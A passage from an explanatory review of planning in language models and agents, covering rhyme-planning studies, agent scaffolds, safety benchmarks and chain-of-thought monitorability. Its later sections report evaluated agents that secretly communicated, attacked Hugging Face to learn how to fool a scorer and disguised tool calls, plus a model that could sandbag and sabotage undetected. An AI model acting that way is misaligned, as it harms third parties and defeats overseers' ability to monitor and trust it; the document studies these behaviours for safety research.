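Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen-3 models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning. Maar and colleagues report both forward and backward planning in all 23 models they tested, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters and include some from the Qwen-3 family. The two teams asked different questions about the middle of the second line.

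| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | Features for the rhyme sound, at the end of the first line | All activations at one position, by the average difference between two groups of rhymes |
| Test of the second line | Does the middle written for a new rhyme suit that rhyme better than the original middle? | If the model sees only the second line without its last word, does it finish with the intended rhyme? |
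| Result | No clear difference | More often than chance in every model |

Both results can be true, because the words before a rhyme might make it only somewhat more likely, which would still be enough to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen's main comparison could also miss a weak effect, because they kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while they compared the two middles. When they stopped steering, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly always after the original middle, but only about 60 percent of the time after the new one. This difference suggests some backward planning, though the figure for the original middle is inflated because they had selected couplets that rhymed successfully.

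Maar and colleagues' test also has a weakness. First lines that end in "bright" or "night" may tend to be about light and darkness, so a second line on the same topic could end in "light" without any plan to rhyme. Steering might not rule this out, because an average over such lines could encode the topic as well as the sound.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a third study, gives a further reason for caution. It examined where in the text a model keeps its information about the rhyme. In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break, before the second line begins, could predict the rhyme well. The researchers then replaced activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of cases, and five attention heads, the components that move information between positions, accounted for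 about 90 percent of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, despite the strong probe results. These two models seem to look back at the last word of the first line whenever they need the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues' steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but only a few models, including Gemma-3-27B, responded strongly to steering at the line break. Steering at the last word may simply change which word the model represents as the rhyme target, which would change the rhyme even if the model had no plan yet.

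These models often seem to prepare for a word shortly before they write it, but they rarely seem to shape a whole line around it. Hanna and Ameisen found features for words the model is about to write, such as one for "night" that becomes active before the model writes "in the night". Steering with such features in ordinary stories sometimes made the larger models write a whole phrase that fitted the feature's word.

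Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, also found mostly short-range information in models' activations. They asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for long lists of random heights. Predictions of later numbers from the activations got much worse with distance. Predictions over a fixed distance improved as the list grew, which Yan and colleagues interpret as planning becoming more stable. But the models always chose their most likely next token, so they may just have settled into patterns, like the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6.

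Hidden planning matters for safety because people often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes. A model that could plan at length without writing anything might pursue a secret goal unnoticed. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but they saw more in larger models, and the largest they analysed this way had 14 billion parameters. None of these studies shows how far ahead the strongest current models plan. Hanna and Ameisen say that monitoring models for hidden planning is still a significant technical challenge, partly because few of the necessary tools exist for large open models. Ma and Rui's results also suggest that a probe alone could raise a false alarm by detecting information that the model never uses.

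### Will training produce a general-purpose search?

Each of these networks plans for a narrow kind of task. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) that more advanced systems will probably contain general-purpose search. This is a process that takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. People seem to have one, since they can work out how to do quite arbitrary jobs.

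He doesn't expect this process to generate whole plans at random and discard the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint. If their calendar is full and shops are everywhere, they first find a free hour, then pick a shop near where they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they also need to go straight home afterwards. Each decision rules out a large group of plans and leaves a smaller problem.

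His case that training will find such a process has three main parts:

- Training favours simple solutions. If a solution needs few parameters, the others can vary freely, so it takes up more of the space that training explores.
- Training on varied tasks favours methods that work for many of them.
- Good heuristics can come from a general recipe. Dropping some of a problem's constraints gives an easier problem whose solution guides the search, as the delete relaxation does for classical planners. The resulting heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a system can reuse them.

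One commenter added that the world itself pushes in this direction. Agents keep meeting situations they have never seen, where memorised responses fail.

Another commenter disputed the argument from simplicity. He thought training favours networks with small weights, which isn't the same as favouring those with a short description. He argued that if most parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink a large model by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. A third commenter replied that the two kinds of simplicity may be nearly equivalent. The second commenter also thought that networks which reuse the same layers would learn search more easily than transformers. Even so, the point about heuristics made him considerably more inclined to expect learned search.

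The experiments give some support to each side. The Sokoban network reuses its layers, and it learned planning rules that work on far larger boards than it trained on. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer doesn't reuse layers, so it had to learn the same lookup separately in several of them, and the number of layers limited how far it could chain backward. In language models, the evidence so far suggests they don't use a single general search. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and question answering depend on different attention heads, and Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities they found as piecemeal. But a model with a general-purpose search might not need it to write a rhyme.

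### Changing the goal of a learned search

If a network did contain a general-purpose search, people might be able to change the search's goal. Wentworth has proposed finding where the network represents that goal and writing in the one people want. Retargetability here is an engineering operation on one network rather than a condition in a theorem. It would remove the risk that training has given the system the wrong goal, but people would still have to specify the right one, which Wentworth regards as a separate hard problem.

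One critic doubted that the goal would be what mattered most. A system might choose the best of ten plans, or a million, but its behavior could depend mostly on how it generated those plans, in which case changing how it chose among them would have little effect. If the system ran something like A\*, its heuristic would be specific to the old goal and would need replacing too. Wentworth replied that relaxation automatically generates heuristics for whatever goal the search receives. HSP does this on the disk-space task, using the same formula to produce estimates for {space} and {space, thesis}.

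The critic then distinguished two designs. In one, the system calls a search as a subroutine, and people need to align the part that decides which problems to give it. In the other, the whole system is a search with one fixed goal, and training would presumably fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. Wentworth had roughly the first design in mind, with a search that calls itself on smaller problems. People would replace only the goal of the outermost call and let the search set its own subgoals. The critic accepted that this might work for such a system, but still expected real systems to rely mostly on habits suited to their training and only a little on search.

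They also disagreed about whether the operation would work on a human brain. Wentworth thought it basically would, though the result would be very unlike a normal person, who mostly acts on stored habits. Someone whose search had a fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly. That is worrying if the new goal leaves anything out, as the goal {space} leaves out the thesis.

Current methods are far from this operation, as the Sokoban network shows. The interventions on it changed its plan, but when they stopped, it usually went back to a better plan for its original goal. Changing the goal would mean altering the weights that start paths at the targets. Even that wouldn't change the network's preference for short paths, which comes from the speed at which paths grow and isn't stored as part of a goal.

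## Planning by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary code, called the scaffold, which passes the model's output to tools such as a file system and returns the results to the model. The scaffold determines when the model plans, how far ahead it plans, and whether anything checks the plan. People can easily redirect the agent by typing a different instruction.

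### Six ways to plan

The standard scaffold, ReAct, has the model plan one step at a time: it writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. This resembles forward search, but forward search tries actions in a model of the world and keeps a frontier of alternatives, whereas a ReAct agent acts on the real disk. If it tries delete-thesis to see what happens, it can't undo the deletion. *DeReAct* (2026) adds some protection. One component has to authorise each action, and another rebuilds the current state from what the environment returned, leaving out the model's unverified reasoning.

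Other agents write a plan first and then execute it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tests a version in which the model writes the plan without access to tools, and the plan is then carried out from a fresh prompt. A person can review such a plan before anything happens, as with a classical plan, but no algorithm has checked that each step will be possible, and the steps may be vague. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building these agents securely, a temporary ReAct agent often executes each step. Approving the step "free some disk space" therefore still leaves that agent many possible actions.

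Delegation resembles HTN planning in that a manager model splits the task and gives the pieces to other copies of the model. But the manager generates the split as it works, so there is no method library to check in advance. A worker may also receive only its own piece, like a planner given one landmark at a time, without being told that the thesis must be preserved.

Some scaffolds run a tree search over the model's outputs. They sample several possible next steps, score them and expand the best. This resembles MCTS and carries the same risk of selecting steps that the evaluator overrates. It differs from MCTS when there is no simulator, because either the model has to predict what each action would do, or the agent has to take the action even though resetting the environment afterwards may not be possible.

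A model can also reason backward from the goal, which is called regression. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) mentions two systems, LLM-Regress and NL-PDDL, that combine regression with a language model's common sense. Regression's check for deleted facts fails if the language model supplies an action's effects and omits one.

Finally, a language model can hand the search to a classical planner. In LLM+P, the model translates the problem into PDDL, a standard language for planning tasks, and the planner solves it. The planner can be sound and optimal, but only for the task as the model wrote it. In LLM-Modulo systems, the model proposes plans itself and external programs check them for faults.

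### Checking what a model proposes

In Shrestha and colleagues' own system, CGAP, a program translates the agent's list of tools into PDDL actions, turning each tool's required inputs into preconditions and its outputs into effects. The language model only turns the user's request into goals, one for each result the user wants. Breadth-first search then finds a shortest plan.

Tool outputs are unknown during planning, so the planner tracks only whether a value of the right kind is available. Suppose a user asks for Monday's weather in Paris and Nice and Tuesday's weather in Nice. The planner returns five calls, consisting of one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. It includes only one city lookup because it doesn't distinguish the coordinates of Paris from those of Nice. During execution, the language model proposes a second city lookup and a second date lookup, for a total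 of seven calls. A deterministic program checks every proposal and rejects any that would make the rest of the plan invalid.

Shrestha and colleagues prove that certain rules hold whatever the language model proposes:

- A call runs only if its preconditions hold in the state that the program tracks.
- Every argument comes from a user's message, an earlier tool result or a preset default, possibly after a fixed conversion.
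- A result counts as delivered only if a successful call produced it and the system accepted it.
- If an exhaustive search finds no plan, no series of calls that passes the checks can complete the request.

These guarantees apply to the translated tool list, which may be wrong or incomplete. The language model can also misread the request or cite the wrong value. Another check uses a language model to judge whether each result matches the request, but it runs after the call and can't undo a mistaken deletion.

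CGAP beat an ordinary tool-calling agent by 5.1 to 28.9 points in all 15 comparisons, which covered three language models and four benchmarks. The table gives the scores for one of the models, gpt-oss-20b. The last two columns show the scores when only CGAP's planner is replaced, either with the language model or with a program that chains backward from the goals and ignores deletions.

| Benchmark | Ordinary agent | CGAP with search | Language model plans | Backward chaining, no deletions |
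|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 52.3 | 81.2 | 64.4 | 78.1 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 47.6 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 34.0 | 52.0 | 42.0 | 52.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 47.4 | 61.4 | 53.5 | 59.6 |

This is one of the few experiments that change only the planner inside a modern agent. Letting the language model plan lowered all four scores, though with GPT-5 mini the loss was at most 4.8 points. Backward chaining did about as well as search, except in ToolSandbox scenarios where a tool works only in certain states. For example, the agent can't send a message while mobile service is off. In these scenarios, the backward planner scored 8.9 points lower, which Shrestha and colleagues attribute to the missing deletions.

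The scores measure success, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that their guarantees make an agent safe to deploy. Given the goal {space}, CGAP would delete the thesis, as any other optimal planner would, and its model might not include the loss. Tool descriptions usually list only inputs and outputs, so CGAP represents a deletion only if an engineer adds it, which no one did for three of the four benchmarks.

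### Dangers that the planner has to infer

A plan can pass every check of this kind and still hurt someone. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models write such plans. Its benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 robot tasks, each with a danger counter that starts at 0. Some actions raise the counter under certain conditions. For example, putting a knife on a table raises it if a child is nearby, but putting the knife in a drawer doesn't. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at 0.

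The language model receives the ordinary planning task, including the fact that a child is near the table, but not the counter or the rules that increase it. A program then runs the plan and reads the result, so the assessment doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

A classical planner with the same information would often do badly. No action in its version of the task depends on where the child is, and the safe plan is typically one step longer, so an optimal planner would leave the knife on the table. A language model might do better because it has learned that knives are dangerous to children.

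In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. They also ran each plan as if every action's preconditions held, to measure how often each model avoided danger regardless of whether its plan worked.

| Model | Reached the goal | Avoided danger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
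| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |

Among the 18 open models, a model ten times larger reached the goal 26.8 percentage points more often on average, but avoided danger only 4.5 points more often. The share of tasks a model completed safely was close to the product of these two rates, so larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans reached the goal.

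By the same arithmetic, better planning also produces more plans that are both workable and dangerous. Workability matters because a plan that fails at the first step harms nobody. The smallest model in the table almost never wrote a workable dangerous plan, whereas Llama-3.1-405B did so on about a quarter of tasks and DeepSeek on 43 percent. The three models that avoided danger most often, 71 to 81 percent of the time, were all proprietary models that reason before answering. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since the open reasoning models stayed below 57 percent.

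Models had particular trouble recognising social dangers, such as breaches of privacy or a delivery robot interrupting a church service. Irrelevant actions also made them less likely to avoid danger. When Zhang and colleagues added up to 64 irrelevant actions to a task, GPT-5-mini still reached the goal almost every time, but its rate of avoiding danger fell by 24.4 percentage points. An agent on a real computer has far more irrelevant actions available than it would in most benchmarks.

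The percentages probably overstate how often these models would fail on typical tasks, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 1,044 tasks for being hard. The newest models may do better. Every model wrote its whole plan in advance, so the results don't show whether another agent design would have been safer.

### The same model in different scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared four designs using the same six models. Each model answered questions from four safety benchmarks directly, in a ReAct loop, with a second copy of itself as critic, and by delegation. In delegation, the model split each question into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a final call combined the answers.

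Across 60,112 scored answers, the ReAct loop and the critic each changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point, while delegation lowered it by 7.3 points. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variation in results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent.

Delegation often removed information. The calls that answered the parts rarely saw the multiple-choice options, so they were in effect answering a different question. An instruction to keep the thesis could be lost in the same way. The effect of delegation also differed widely between models, which the average does not show. On questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, delegation made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

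These benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusals, not harmful actions. The ReAct agent had only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and it used a tool in about a quarter of its runs. The small effect of ReAct here is therefore weak evidence about agents that can delete files. Gringras also cites an earlier study in which Yin and colleagues used 750 tasks for embodied agents and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

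*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also compares a ReAct loop with an agent that plans first, using the same model for both, but it measures capability. No study seems to have held the model fixed and counted side effects or unauthorised steps across all six designs.

### Testing for instrumental subgoals

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests for instrumental subgoals in a model's responses. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people, and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. A second language model scores each response from 0 to 1, and responses that score at least 0.5 count as instrumental.

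Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, 2026) used it to follow the model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its later training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows five of the 16 versions they tested.

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses (95% interval) | Agreement between two judges |
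|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% (15.8–35.5) | 75.0% |
| After paired answers | 38.2% (27.6–48.7) | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% (34.2–57.9) | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% (13.2–31.6) | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% (5.3–19.7) | 88.2% |

The rate rose and then fell below its starting point. A larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4 percent compared with 35.5 percent after the example answers, but Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the versions in between. The results count against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily increases this behaviour, at least in this family. The height of the peak is uncertain because the two judges disagreed most there.

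A test like this shows what a model writes when somebody describes a tempting situation, but not whether the model has a matching goal or would act on it. Some prompts also invite the behaviour, for instance by asking the model to include steps that people might not notice immediately. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a lower score for strategically appearing aligned could mean less of that reasoning or just less willingness to express it. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response might matter too, because a version that reasoned at greater length could have run out of space before reaching its plan.

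### A case from OpenAI's own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating pursued harmful subgoals on real systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were assigned to exploit weaknesses in test software, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

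Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. To do that they needed to know how it worked, and the attack on another company's systems seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out. Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this, but each step served the goal of getting a passing score.

The order of the agents' reasons doesn't reveal the order of their search. Written out like this, the reasons look like backward chaining, but forward search can find a plan with the same causal links. Agents also delegated work without a method library. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, either directly or through others.

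The incident can't show how much the agents' way of planning contributed, because there was no comparison group with the same model and tasks but a different scaffold. Several models took part, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype. Impossible tasks and a shared software service that let agents exchange messages also contributed. METR notes that its data omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity and that it had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

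OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This suggests that changing the model can make a large difference, though the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

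### Is the written reasoning a true record?

Current models usually write out a chain of thought before they act, and monitoring programs can read it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report OpenAI's view that its monitoring would probably have caught the July activity if it had been running. That depends on the text reflecting how the model actually reached its decision. Davies and Bearman list three ways it can fail to do so, each of which needs its own test:

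| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning, and check whether the answer gets worse |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether performance drops |

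The evidence from such tests is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which models followed a hint without mentioning it, and others in which they kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. An unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the rest of the stated reasoning is false. According to research cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the reasoning may be incomplete only because the model was limited in how much it could write.

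*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, based on whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. On the disk-space task, if an agent says it purged the cache to protect the thesis, an observer would predict that it will also spare the thesis when the cache is empty. The paper finds that models' explanations do help with such predictions.

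The newest models have made this kind of monitoring harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in the wording of Astra's reasoning. It also found that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a model can behave better even as its reasoning becomes less informative.

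Davies and Bearman note that Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. They cite press reports, which OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed, that Astra passes information through the same layers repeatedly, as the Sokoban network does. This would let it do more of its planning without writing it down. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative.

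A complete log of an A\* search contains every plan the search generated, including the harmful ones, but a language model can consider a harmful plan, such as deleting the thesis, without writing it down. An auditor can still check the record of the agent's actions, though that isn't always reliable either. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made some tool calls look like different ones, though only on a small scale.
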